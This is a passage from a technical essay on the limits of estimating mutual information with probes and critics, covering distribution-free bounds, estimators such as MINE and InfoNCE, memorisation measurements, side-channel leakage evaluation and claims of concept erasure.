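We draw a sample from each distribution, one label at a time. When a label comes from the part the distributions share, we use it in both samples. Otherwise, we draw a tail value separately for each. The two samples then have the same counts unless a tail value repeats in one of them, which has probability at most 0.505/k per sample. The rule's output exceeds ln(2kN²) with probability at most δ on the new distribution, and therefore with probability at most δ + 1.01/k on the original. McAllester and Stratos get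 the same constants by assuming that the counts follow the same distribution in both cases when no tail value repeats. That assumption is only approximately true, and drawing the samples together avoids it.

With δ = 0.01 and k = 34, the limit is 2 ln N + 4.2 and the probability is 0.96, which fits the main theorem.

A similar argument covers rules that use the labels and representations themselves, not just the counts. If we draw a list of M pairs from the true distribution and then draw N pairs from the list with replacement, the result is indistinguishable from N independent pairs from the true distribution as long as no entry comes up twice. But the list has only M entries, so the mutual information under it is at most ln M. If M is 148N², ln M is about 2 ln N + 5, and the probability that some entry comes up twice is only about 0.3%.

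A valid rule can get fairly close to the ceiling. Let c be the probability that two independently drawn labels are equal. By Jensen's inequality, the entropy is at least −log₂ c bits. If c were above about 44/N², a sample of N labels would contain a repeat at least 99% of the time. If 24,958 sampled labels are all different, we can therefore conclude with 99% confidence that the entropy is at least about 24 bits, compared with the ceiling of 36.4 bits.

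Splitting a large label into small ones does not avoid the problem. The entropy of a sentence is the sum, over its words, of each word's entropy given all the words before it. Each term is at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but a researcher would need to see what follows the same context many times to bound it from below, and long contexts almost never repeat.

### The label's entropy is the obstacle

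Only one of the probe bound's two terms, the label's entropy, causes this difficulty. Hoeffding's inequality still bounds the cross-entropy well when the label has many possible values. For a label with 2¹²⁸ possible values and 1% mixing, the loss is capped at 134.6 bits. With 24,958 test examples, the 95% margin is then 1.2 bits, under 1% of the label's maximum entropy.

An upper bound on entropy requires only one model that predicts the labels well, but a lower bound requires ruling out every better model, including those nobody has thought of. McAllester and Stratos compare proving a lower bound on entropy to proving that superintelligence does not exist, and are not surprised that such proofs are infeasible.

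Pseudo-random numbers show how much a better model could lower an entropy estimate. Suppose a program picks one of 2³⁰ seeds at random and expands it into a 128-bit string. A sample of 1,000 strings will almost certainly contain no repeats and will pass ordinary tests of randomness. But the entropy is at most 30 bits, because the program can produce at most 2³⁰ different strings, and anyone who knows the program can list them.

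### Labels with a known distribution

Researchers who generate the labels themselves know H(T) exactly. Their bound needs to hold only for distributions with the same label frequencies, so the theorem's premise fails. The proof also fails, because it replaces the label distribution with one of lower entropy.

Suppose each label is a uniformly random 128-bit string, so its entropy is 128 bits, and a probe recovers the whole string from the representation in all 1,000 test cases. Before the test, the researcher gives 99% of the probability to the probe's predicted string and spreads the other 1% uniformly over all strings. A correct prediction then has a loss of 0.0145 bits, and a wrong one has a loss of 128 + log₂ 100 = 134.6 bits.

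If the true error rate is e, the probability of 1,000 correct predictions in a row is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 1% once e exceeds 0.46%, so the error rate is at most 0.46% with 99% confidence. Hence

$$H_q(T \mid R) \;\le\; 0.014 + 0.0046 \times 134.6 \approx 0.63 \text{ bits}$$

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; 128 - 0.63 \approx 127.4 \text{ bits}$$

The calculation relies on the loss taking only two values. General inequalities for capped losses give somewhat weaker results, but all of them are far above the distribution-free ceiling for 1,000 examples.

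| Method, at 99% confidence | Certified information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Limit on the error rate | 127.4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 126.3 |
| Hoeffding | 121.1 |
| Ceiling for any distribution-free method | 27.1 |

The guarantee depends on where the strings came from. If the program with 2³⁰ seeds generated them, the same test results would be consistent with only 30 bits of information, and the mistake would be undetectable from the data.

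Known randomness can also help with natural text. A researcher could insert a random 40-digit number, which has 133 bits of entropy, into each document and train a probe to recover it. Because the number is a function of the document, the data-processing inequality implies that the representation has at least as much information about the document as about the number. The probe's bound is therefore valid for the whole document, but it measures only how well the representation preserves the inserted digits.

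Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) likewise note in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that Barber and Agakov's bound is usable when the entropy is known.

### A difference of two cross-entropies

For natural text, McAllester and Stratos give up the guarantee and estimate the entropy with a second model. This model, m, predicts the label without the representation. Their difference-of-entropies estimator subtracts the probe's loss from the loss of m. With unlimited test data, the result is

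$$H_m(T) - H_q(T \mid R) = I(T;R) + D\big(p(t)\,\|\,m(t)\big) - \text{gap}$$

The error of m raises the estimate and the gap lowers it, so the estimator is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It is accurate only when both errors are small or about equal in size.

McAllester and Stratos applied it to pairs of related news articles and to English–German translation pairs. In each pair, one text was the label and the other stood in for the representation. An LSTM language model predicted the label without the other text as input, and a translation model with attention predicted the label from the other text.

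| Pairs | Loss without the other text (nats) | Loss with it (nats) | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related articles | 1,131.7 | 1,048.3 | 120.3 |
| Translations | 81.7 | 43.8 | 54.7 |

With shuffled pairs, the estimates were −2.4 bits for articles and −2.6 for translations, close to the true value of zero. The two models' errors therefore nearly cancel when the other text is irrelevant, but they may not when it is relevant. A related article can supply names and facts that a stronger language model could predict without it, either from its training or from the first few sentences of the label text. The estimate would then include information that the label text does not really share with the other article.

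The estimate for articles is sensitive to such errors because it is a small difference between two large losses. If a better language model reduced the loss without the other text by 7.4% but left the loss with it unchanged, the estimate would fall from 120 bits to zero. For translations, it would take a 46% reduction to bring the estimate to zero. A better model would probably lower both losses, so the net effect is hard to predict.

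### Critics and the batch-size limit

Another family of methods avoids estimating the label's entropy by training a critic f(r, t), which scores how well a label and a representation go together. Poole and colleagues derive these methods from the probe bound. They turn the critic into a probe by setting

$$q(t \mid r) = \frac{p(t)\,e^{f(r,t)}}{Z(r)}, \qquad Z(r) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim p(t)}\big[e^{f(r,t)}\big]$$

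The true label frequencies p(t) are part of this probe, so H(T) cancels when it is put into the bound. What remains, in nats, is the average of f over true pairs minus the average of ln Z(r). Jensen's inequality then gives the Donsker-Varadhan bound:

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

A random pair combines a representation with a label from an independent example. Researchers can make random pairs by shuffling the labels, so they can estimate both terms without knowing the label's entropy. MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network as the critic and replaces both expectations with sample averages.

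The difficulty is now in estimating the average of eᶠ, which very rare pairs can dominate. In the example of the 128-bit strings, suppose the critic gives 1,000 to a pair whose label matches the representation and 0 to any other pair. Random pairs match with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so a sample of them will almost certainly contain no match. The sample average of eᶠ is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the estimate is 1,000 nats, although the label's entropy is only 88.7 nats. The true average of eᶠ includes the matches and gives the correct bound of 88.7 nats. Poole and colleagues point out that MINE's estimates are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds.

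Belghazi and colleagues claimed that their estimator needs only a polynomial number of samples. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a mistake in the proof, which applied Hoeffding's inequality to eᶠ but used the range of f. With the correct range, the number of samples needed is exponential in the largest value of f.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even the ideal critic does not escape this problem. For an ideal critic, up to a constant, eᶠ is the ratio ρ of a pair's probability among true pairs to its probability among random pairs. The average of ρ over random pairs is 1, and its variance is

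$$\mathrm{Var}[\rho] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[\rho] - 1 \;\ge\; e^{\mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[\ln \rho]} - 1 = e^{I(T;R)} - 1$$

The equality holds because weighting random pairs by ρ gives the distribution of true pairs. The inequality is Jensen's, and the average of ln ρ over true pairs is the mutual information I in nats. The variance of the average of ρ over n random pairs is therefore at least (e^I − 1)/n.

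If the representation determines which of 16 equally likely tags applies, e^I is 16. With 24,958 random pairs, the standard deviation can be as small as 0.025 under the theorem, so a critic can work well. For the 128-bit strings, e^I is 2¹²⁸, and reducing the variance to 1 would take about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs.

An estimator can be correct on average and still be misleading in practice. The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces the logarithm with a linear term:

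$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\big[e^{f-1}\big]$$

Sample averages give an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. With the ideal critic for the 128-bit strings, f is 89.7 for matching pairs, and e^(f−1) is zero for all others. The estimate is therefore 89.7 nats in practically every sample, 1 nat above the true value. It is unbiased only because roughly one in 10³⁸ random pairs matches, and a match would make the estimate enormously negative.

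Song and Ermon reduce the variance by limiting eᶠ to a fixed range in the average over random pairs. Their estimator, SMILE, had much lower variance than NWJ in their tests on Gaussian data. But they don't limit the critic's scores for true pairs, so the estimate can exceed the mutual information. In the example with a score of 1,000, SMILE would still give 1,000 nats.

InfoNCE, from 2018 work by van den Oord and colleagues on contrastive predictive coding, is stable but has a low ceiling. It takes a batch of K true pairs and uses the critic to pick each pair's correct partner out of all K candidates. If L is the cross-entropy of that choice in nats, then

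$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; \ln K - L$$

Poole and colleagues were the first to prove that ln K minus the cross-entropy, where K is the batch size, is a lower bound on mutual information. Since a cross-entropy is never negative, the bound cannot exceed ln K. With a batch of 128, the maximum is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. Even if the probe always chooses correctly, we learn only that the representation can distinguish 128 candidates. Certifying 128 bits would need a batch of 2¹²⁸ pairs.

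Poole and colleagues also combine NWJ with InfoNCE. A parameter α between 0 and 1 raises the ceiling to ln(K/α), but lowering α increases the variance. None of the bounds they tested had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

In *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025) derive a newer lower bound on mutual information from the cross-entropy of a classifier that distinguishes true pairs from random ones, and they report stable, low-variance estimates. Measuring large values still requires enormous samples. By their formula, a lower bound of 20 nats requires a cross-entropy of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Each misclassified pair adds at least 0.69 nats to the total before averaging, so the classifier could make at most one mistake in about 32 million pairs. Confirming such a low error rate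 with 99% confidence would take nearly 150 million test pairs, even if the classifier got every one right.

### Is the limit ln N or 2 ln N?

McAllester and Stratos prove a separate limit for the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p ‖ s). Even if a researcher knows p completely, no distribution-free high-confidence lower bound on the divergence computed from N samples of s can reliably exceed ln N.

The proof replaces s with a mixture that has weight 1/N on p and the rest on s. The mixture's probabilities are at least 1/N of p's, so its divergence from p is at most ln N, and a rule that gives a lower bound above ln N on the mixture has failed. At least a quarter of the time, all N samples from the mixture come from s, so the rule exceeds ln N on the mixture at least a quarter as often as it does on s. If the rule fails with probability at most δ on the mixture, it therefore exceeds ln N on s with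 probability at most 4δ.

Mutual information is the divergence between the distribution of true pairs and that of randomly matched pairs. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, therefore conclude that any high-confidence lower bound on it needs e^I samples. They use this to explain why networks trained to maximise such bounds often learn incomplete representations. In video, for example, the information shared by successive frames grows with the number of objects, but a network can tell the true next frame from a random one by tracking only a few of them.

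The conclusion is slightly too strong for mutual information. The divergence theorem requires a rule valid for every p and s, but for mutual information, the random pairs always have the same label and representation frequencies as the true pairs. Counting repeated labels makes use of this constraint. Suppose a probe correctly recovers 24,958 different 128-bit labels whose distribution is unknown. The lack of repeats certifies about 24 bits of label entropy, and the probe's cross-entropy is at most about 0.04 bits with 99% confidence. The mutual information is therefore at least about 24 bits, which is more than log₂ N = 14.6. The required sample size still grows exponentially with the mutual information I, but only as e^(I/2).

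### Tests where the answer is known

McAllester and Stratos compared these estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors. Each coordinate of one vector has correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of the other, so the true mutual information is −64 ln(1 − ρ²) nats. Each estimator was trained for 3,000 steps, with 128 new pairs at each step. The table gives the final estimates in nats.

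| True information | Difference of entropies | Donsker-Varadhan | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 4.19 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 |
| 18.41 | 18.38 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 |
| 106.29 | 104.18 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 |

The difference-of-entropies estimator was the most accurate in every case. InfoNCE stopped at its upper limit of ln 128. Donsker-Varadhan, MINE and NWJ gave estimates above ln 128, but McAllester and Stratos warn that these are unrepresentative. The estimators were very unstable and often failed because of numerical overflow.

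Each estimator's learning rate, network size and other settings were chosen to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value. This tuning requires knowing the true value, so the table shows each method's best-case performance. The data also suited the difference-of-entropies estimator, because its Gaussian models belonged to the same family as the true distribution. A version that used logistic distributions, which are outside that family, still gave 104.16 nats, but the data's independent coordinates are far easier to model than text.

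Song and Ermon tested estimators on images, where the true mutual information is unknown but some of its properties are known. For instance, the mutual information between two independent images and their top rows should be twice that between one image and its top rows. For the critic-based estimators, the ratio was close to 2 only when there were very few rows, and it fell towards 1 as the number of rows grew. An estimator that trains separate models of the joint and individual distributions, as in the difference of entropies, gave a ratio of almost exactly 2 but failed to give zero for independent variables. Song and Ermon conclude that critic-based estimators do badly when the mutual information is large, and that estimators that model the distributions do badly when it is small.

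### Millions of bits in a network's weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured far more than 36 bits by using random data with known entropy. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so every sequence has an entropy of exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Their measurement is the total entropy of the sequences minus the trained model's total loss on them.

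This calculation applies the probe bound to different variables. The label is the whole data set, the representation is the model's weights, and the probe is the fixed procedure the network uses to compute probabilities from its weights. Training loss is therefore the right quantity here, although it would be misleading for an ordinary probe. The weights are supposed to depend on the training data, and the aim is to measure how much of that data they contain.

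For each model, Morris and colleagues enlarged the data set until the total number of bits stored stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. Their models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. The researchers note that these figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best weights.

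*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the experiment with random labels and a different family of transformers. A straight-line fit over six model widths gives 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 if the line must pass through the origin. Both figures are less than a quarter of the earlier 3.6. The researchers chose the random distribution in both studies, so the difference must come from the task, the architecture or the training, not from uncertainty about the entropy.

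Morris and colleagues also measured memorisation of real text, whose entropy they did not know. Instead of the entropy, they used the loss of a reference model, either one of the same size trained on much more text or a stronger one. Their estimate is the number of bits by which the trained model improves on the reference, so a better reference could shrink it. They also gave each sequence the higher of the trained and reference models' probabilities. These probabilities can sum to as much as 2 over all sequences, which can inflate the estimate by up to 1 bit per sequence.

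### A long text in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, asked how much text a single vector can hold. For each text, they put a separate trainable vector in front of the text and adjusted it until a frozen language model predicted the text as well as possible. The language model acts as a fixed probe, and the vector is the representation.

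With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce texts of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. To measure the information, they subtracted the model's loss with the vector from its loss without it:

| Source of text | Longest text (tokens) | Reduction in loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

The reduction was similar for all three sources, although the random texts were half as long. Kuratov and colleagues conclude that a vector's capacity depends on how much uncertainty it has to remove, not on the length of the text. The fan fiction appeared online after October 2024, so memorisation of training data is unlikely to explain the result.

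The entropy of the books and the fan fiction is unknown, so these figures are differences of cross-entropies, not lower bounds on mutual information. A vector that lets the model reproduce a text almost perfectly contains nearly all of the text's entropy. A stronger language model would predict the same book with a lower loss, so the figure for the same vector would be smaller.

The random words come from a list of 100,000, so if all are equally likely, each has an entropy of 16.6 bits. Kuratov and colleagues subtracted the loss with the vector from the language model's own loss, which on average is at least as high as the entropy. Subtracting the loss with the vector from 16.6 bits per word instead would give a valid lower bound on the mutual information.

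Even the estimated amounts are a small part of what a vector could store. A vector for Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, and the reduction for books was 2,120 bits. These vectors were also found by searching for the best possible input. The experiments therefore show how much a language model can decode from one vector, but the activations it computes for ordinary text may contain much less information that it can decode.

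## What a low estimate can and cannot show

When a probe estimate is near zero, the probe's cross-entropy is close to H(T). The conditional entropy H(T|R) can be anything from zero up to that cross-entropy, so the mutual information can be anything from about zero up to H(T). For example, if a probe for the English tags had a loss of 3.60 bits, the vectors could contain anywhere from 0.01 to all 3.61 bits of information about the tag. A negative estimate, which may only mean that the probe is overconfident, is compatible with the same range of mutual information.

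### A label that no feasible probe can predict

An extreme case comes from cryptography. The AES cipher, which protects most web traffic, uses a secret key to turn any 128-bit string into another 128-bit string. Let the representation be a uniformly random 128-bit string, and let the label be the first bit of its encryption under one fixed key. The string determines the label, so H(T|R) is zero. Half of all strings have the label 1, so the mutual information is exactly 1 bit.

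A probe that does better than chance here would break AES. Suppose a training procedure produced probes that were right on 60% of new strings. If the labels came from coin tosses instead, its probes would be right on only 50%, because the training data is unrelated to new tosses. The procedure would therefore distinguish AES from a random function. Cryptographers believe that AES is pseudorandom, meaning that no feasible computation can do this.

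A network with the AES key built into its weights would still be a perfect probe. The chip on a payment card can run AES, so the network need not be very large. The 150 training labels are enough to determine the key, since a wrong key matches all of them with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁵⁰ and there are 2¹²⁸ keys. But training would have to search through those keys. So a family of probes can contain a perfect one that no known training method would find.

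### No upper bound from samples alone

With unlimited computation, a researcher who knew that the label came from AES could try every key. Without such knowledge, computation does not help if every representation in the sample is different. Each representation then appears with only one label, so the labels could be random noise or an arbitrary function of the representation.

We can prove this with the lists of pairs we used to show the limit on large lower bounds. Suppose a rule computes a number U from N examples and, for every distribution, U is at least I(T;R) with probability 1 − δ. Take any distribution whose representations practically never repeat. Draw a list of M pairs from it, then draw the N examples from the list with replacement.

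Each representation occurs only once in the list, so the list determines its label. Under the list distribution, H(T|R) is therefore zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the labels in the list, which is very close to H(T) when M is large. U is also valid for this distribution, so it must be at least that entropy with probability 1 − δ.

As in the earlier proof, the N draws look exactly like N independent examples from the original population unless some entry comes up twice, which has a probability of at most N²/(2M). Hence, on the original population and for any small ε,

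$$P\big(U \ge H(T) - \varepsilon\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta - \frac{N^2}{2M} - P\big(\text{label entropy of the list} < H(T) - \varepsilon\big)$$

With 24,958 examples and a list of a trillion pairs, N²/(2M) is 0.03%. The list can be arbitrarily long, so the last two terms can be made negligible. Even if the labels are pure noise, an upper-bound rule that is valid 95% of the time must therefore give practically H(T) or more in at least 95% of samples. The ceiling that McAllester and Stratos proved for certified lower bounds rises with the logarithm of the sample size, but a certified upper bound doesn't improve with N at all while the representations stay distinct.

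### Assumptions that give an upper bound

Repeated inputs remove the ambiguity. Suppose the label is binary and the researcher can get two independent labels for the same representation. If label 1 has probability p there, the two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The entropy of a binary label is at least 4p(1 − p), so if D is the average rate of disagreement,

$$H(T \mid R) \ge 2D, \qquad I(T;R) \le 1 - 2D$$

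If 500 of 1,000 independent pairs disagree, Hoeffding's inequality gives D above 0.461 with 95% confidence, so the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits. For the AES label, every pair would agree, so the upper bound would be the trivial 1 bit.

If p is smooth, changing by at most L per unit of distance, near neighbours can stand in for repeats. When the researcher divides the sample into pairs of neighbours no more than s apart, the upper limit rises by at most 2(Ls)², which is 0.02 bits if Ls is 0.1. But in 768 dimensions even the nearest neighbours are usually far apart, and nobody can check L from the data. For AES, no useful L exists, because changing one bit of the input flips the label about half the time.

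A third option is to use a known model of how the representation depends on the label. If the model and the label frequencies are exactly right, simulation gives the mutual information itself. Even an approximately right model can find information that general-purpose methods miss. Reinhardt and colleagues simulated a system whose input changed only the variance and covariance of its two outputs, not their means. Estimators that train a critic found almost no information, while a model that predicted the outputs' covariance from the input reached the true value with about 1,000 training examples. When the outputs were wrongly modeled as uncorrelated, the estimate was too low but still a valid lower bound.

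A researcher can also create a known model by adding noise. If they clip each of d coordinates to the range from −1 to 1 and then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the result contains at most (d/2) log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits about anything. With 768 coordinates, lowering this limit to 0.1 bits requires a σ of about 74, which would also destroy nearly all the other information in the representation.

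### Testing whether the information is zero

Deciding whether the mutual information is zero is a different problem from estimating its size. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels, can answer half of it without assumptions about the distribution. The researcher computes the probe estimate with the real labels, then shuffles the labels among the examples and repeats the whole procedure, including training, B times. The p-value is

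$$\frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled estimates at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

If the label and representation are independent and the examples are independent of each other, the real order of the labels is as likely as any shuffled order. The p-value is then 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time, however bad the probe is. If retraining the probe for every shuffle takes too much compute, the researcher can train one probe and shuffle only the test labels. When all the words in a document share a label, such as its author, the researcher has to shuffle the labels by document rather than by word.

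Rejecting independence is evidence that the mutual information is above zero, but the amount may be tiny. A probe that predicts a balanced binary label correctly 51% of the time gives a lower bound of only 0.0003 bits. A test of its accuracy would almost certainly reject independence with 100,000 test examples, but would do so only about 16% of the time with 1,000.

Failure to reject means that this probe found no dependence in this many examples. For the AES label, every feasible test at the 5% level rejects about as often as it would for coin tosses. The argument with lists shows that, even with unlimited computation, a test that rejects at most 5% of the time on pure noise also rejects at most about 5% of the time, on average, on lists in which the representation fully determines the label.

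A positive control makes a non-rejection more informative. The researcher runs the same test on a representation known to contain a small amount of information, for example one with a weak signal added. If the test usually detects that signal, a non-rejection on the representation being studied is evidence against a signal of that size and form, but not against information in another form.

### Evidence that a secret does not leak

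Security evaluators need evidence that information is absent more than most users of probes do. A chip's power consumption varies with the data it processes, so an attacker who records it may be able to work out a secret key. Here the label is the secret value and the representation is the recorded measurements, called a trace. The number of traces an optimal attack needs is inversely proportional to the mutual information between the secret value and a trace, so underestimating this information makes a chip look safer than it is.

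Renauld and colleagues introduced perceived information in 2011 to measure what an evaluator's own model can extract, as Masure, Cassiers and colleagues recount in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators* (2023). Perceived information is the secret's entropy minus the model's cross-entropy, the same quantity as the probe bound. Bronchain and colleagues showed in 2019 that it never exceeds the mutual information. *Towards Easy Leakage Certification* points out that the quality of an evaluation may therefore depend heavily on the quality of the evaluator.

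Bronchain and colleagues therefore also looked for an upper bound. They counted how often each trace value occurred with each secret value and computed the mutual information from those counts. The result is, on average, at least the true value, because counts from a finite sample make the secret look more predictable than it is. Masure and colleagues proved that with Q secret values, B possible traces and N recorded ones, the average excess approaches BQ/(2N) nats for large N.

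The number of possible traces grows exponentially with the length of a trace. With 16 secret values and four measurements of 4 bits each, B is 65,536, and reducing the excess to 0.01 nats takes about 52 million traces. With ten measurements, it would take almost 900 trillion. If no trace occurs twice, the trace appears to determine the secret in the counts, so the upper bound is the secret's full entropy. Like the argument with lists, the method works only where inputs repeat.

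For longer traces, Bronchain and colleagues suggested computing how much information there would be if a simpler model were true. They conjectured that this hypothetical information is at least as large as the model's perceived information. Masure and colleagues disproved the conjecture with Gaussian models of a chip that masks its secret with random numbers. Depending on the noise level, the hypothetical information settled at a value equal to, above or below the perceived information. At two of the three noise levels, both were below the true mutual information.

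They propose the training information instead, which is H(T) minus the loss on the training set. For any fixed model, the training loss is correct on average. The best fit to the sample has a training loss no higher than that of the family's truly best model, so

$$\text{perceived information} \;\le\; \text{learnable information} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{training information}]$$

where the learnable information is the most that any model in the family can extract. A training loss is misleading as evidence that information is present, but here it limits how much the family could still find. For a linear probe on the English tags, the training and test losses should differ by about 0.08 bits, so more data could raise the linear estimate by no more than roughly that.

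Masure and colleagues also proved how fast the perceived information approaches the learnable information. For logistic regression on D measurements, the difference shrinks roughly like QD/N if the family contains the true distribution, and in general roughly like the square root of QD/N or faster. These rates do not depend on the chip's noise or countermeasures. But the learnable information may be far below the mutual information. The upper limit on the difference also assumes that training finds the lowest possible training loss, which is realistic for a linear probe but not for an MLP. An MLP trained on plenty of AES labels would have a training loss near 1 bit, even though its family may contain a perfect probe.

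Chip designers use masking to hide secrets from simple tests. The chip splits a secret bit into two shares, a random bit and the sum of that bit and the secret (with 1 + 1 = 0). Each share on its own is independent of the secret, but the two together determine it. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests of one measurement at a time miss such leaks. It also reports that the creators of a public data set of masked AES traces listed the internal variables that leaked, and that a later study found others.

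Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. If several measurements contain the same information, removing any one of them barely changes the prediction, so methods that test measurements by removing them one at a time rate them all as harmless. Gammell and colleagues train a classifier against an opponent that can hide only a limited number of measurements, and infer the leaks from which ones it hides. Both mistakes can also affect claims that a single neuron or dimension of a network contains no information about a concept.

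In *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024) estimate mutual information by searching automatically for a good classifier and subtracting its log loss from that of a constant prediction. They then use a t-test to check whether the estimates are above zero, and label a system "no leak" if the result is not significant. That label is reliable only if the search found a good enough classifier, and Gupta and colleagues report that earlier detectors based on machine learning tend to miss leaks.

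### Claims that a concept has been erased

Concept erasure changes a representation so that it no longer reveals a chosen concept, such as a person's gender. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proposed a linear method with a proven guarantee. The method rescales the representation to have equal variance in every direction, removes the directions correlated with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a binary concept.

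After erasure, every class has the same mean representation. A linear probe's cross-entropy is convex in its scores, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing each representation with its class mean cannot increase the cross-entropy. Those means are all equal, so no linear probe can have a lower cross-entropy than the best constant prediction. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that if no linear probe improves on the best constant prediction, the class means must be equal.

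A variable can fully determine a label even when its mean is the same in every class. In the earlier example, x is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the label is "yes" for 2 and 3. Both classes have a mean of 2.5, so LEACE would leave x unchanged, and x would still determine the label. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with four points in a plane, where a curved boundary still separates the classes after LEACE.

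The guarantee doesn't even cover every use of a linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal means can leave a score informative under AUROC, which depends only on how the score ranks examples. Suppose the score is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is 1 for 90% of examples and −9 for the rest. Both means are 0, but an example from the second class scores higher than one from the first 90% of the time. If the classes are equally common, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of examples correctly.

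Nonlinear methods aim to remove more, and researchers usually judge them with trained probes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), for example, describes gender as "almost fully erased" when probe accuracy is close to random. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) tested such a claim about their own method more thoroughly. They trained an encoder to make its output independent of the concept while keeping enough information for a decoder, given the concept separately, to reconstruct the original. They prove that the erasure is complete if independence holds in the whole population, but say that training does not guarantee this.

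For each main result, they trained a five-layer MLP three times and reported the highest accuracy on the concept, which is the cautious choice for a claim of erasure. But they also chose the encoder with the best trade-off among five seeds, which favours the claim. They tried three other kinds of probe on BERT representations. The table gives the percentage of concept labels each probe predicted correctly, with race inferred from dialect.

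| Data set and concept | Always guessing the commoner value | Four-layer MLP | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7 | 55.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 |
| Tweets (mentions), race | 50.1 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| Tweets (sentiment), race | 63.1 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 62.4 |

No probe was best in every case. On the tweets labelled for mentions, the MLP scored 2.8 points above the baseline and the nearest-neighbour probe scored 7.2 points above it. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 57.3% implies at least about 0.015 bits of mutual information, ignoring sampling error.

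Simai and colleagues also ran a permutation test on 20 separate samples at each size, using HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence that does not need a trained probe. The test rejected independence every time on the original BERT vectors, which serves as a positive control. The table gives the number of rejections after erasure, where one in 20 is expected by chance.

| Data set | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
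|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (mentions) | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Tweets (sentiment) | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Someone who stopped at 1,000 examples could have reported that the test found no dependence on race. The encoder's training minimised HSIC, the same measure the test used, so a test based on a different measure might have found the remaining dependence with fewer examples.

Another experiment by Simai and colleagues shows that a probe can extract less information than a model's states contain. They used MiMiC, an existing method that applies an invertible map to a language model's states to steer them from toxic to non-toxic. New probes recognised the originally toxic states 71.3% of the time after the map, and 84.9% after the researchers had undone it. Because the classes were balanced, these accuracies imply at least 0.14 and 0.39 bits of mutual information, respectively. An invertible map cannot change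 mutual information, so the mapped states also carried at least 0.39 bits.

A low estimate does not show that a network never encoded a property. If a language model's states determine the prompt, they also determine any property that the prompt determines, so a low estimate for such a property can only mean that it is hard to extract.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports what a nonlinear probe still finds. It claims better task performance at the same linear leakage, but does not guarantee complete removal. The following table gives wording that each kind of evidence supports.

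| Evidence | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| Equal class means in the population | "No linear probe has a lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction." |
| Several trained probes near chance | "These probes, trained on n examples, extracted at most x bits." |
| A shuffled-label test that does not reject | "With N examples, this test did not detect a dependence." |
| A valid upper limit from repeated inputs or known noise | "The representation contains at most x bits about the concept." |

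Only the last kind of evidence limits the mutual information itself. For the tweets labelled for mentions, it would be accurate to report that a nearest-neighbour probe still predicted race correctly 57.3% of the time, compared with 50.1% for a constant guess, and that a dependence was detectable in most samples of 5,000.
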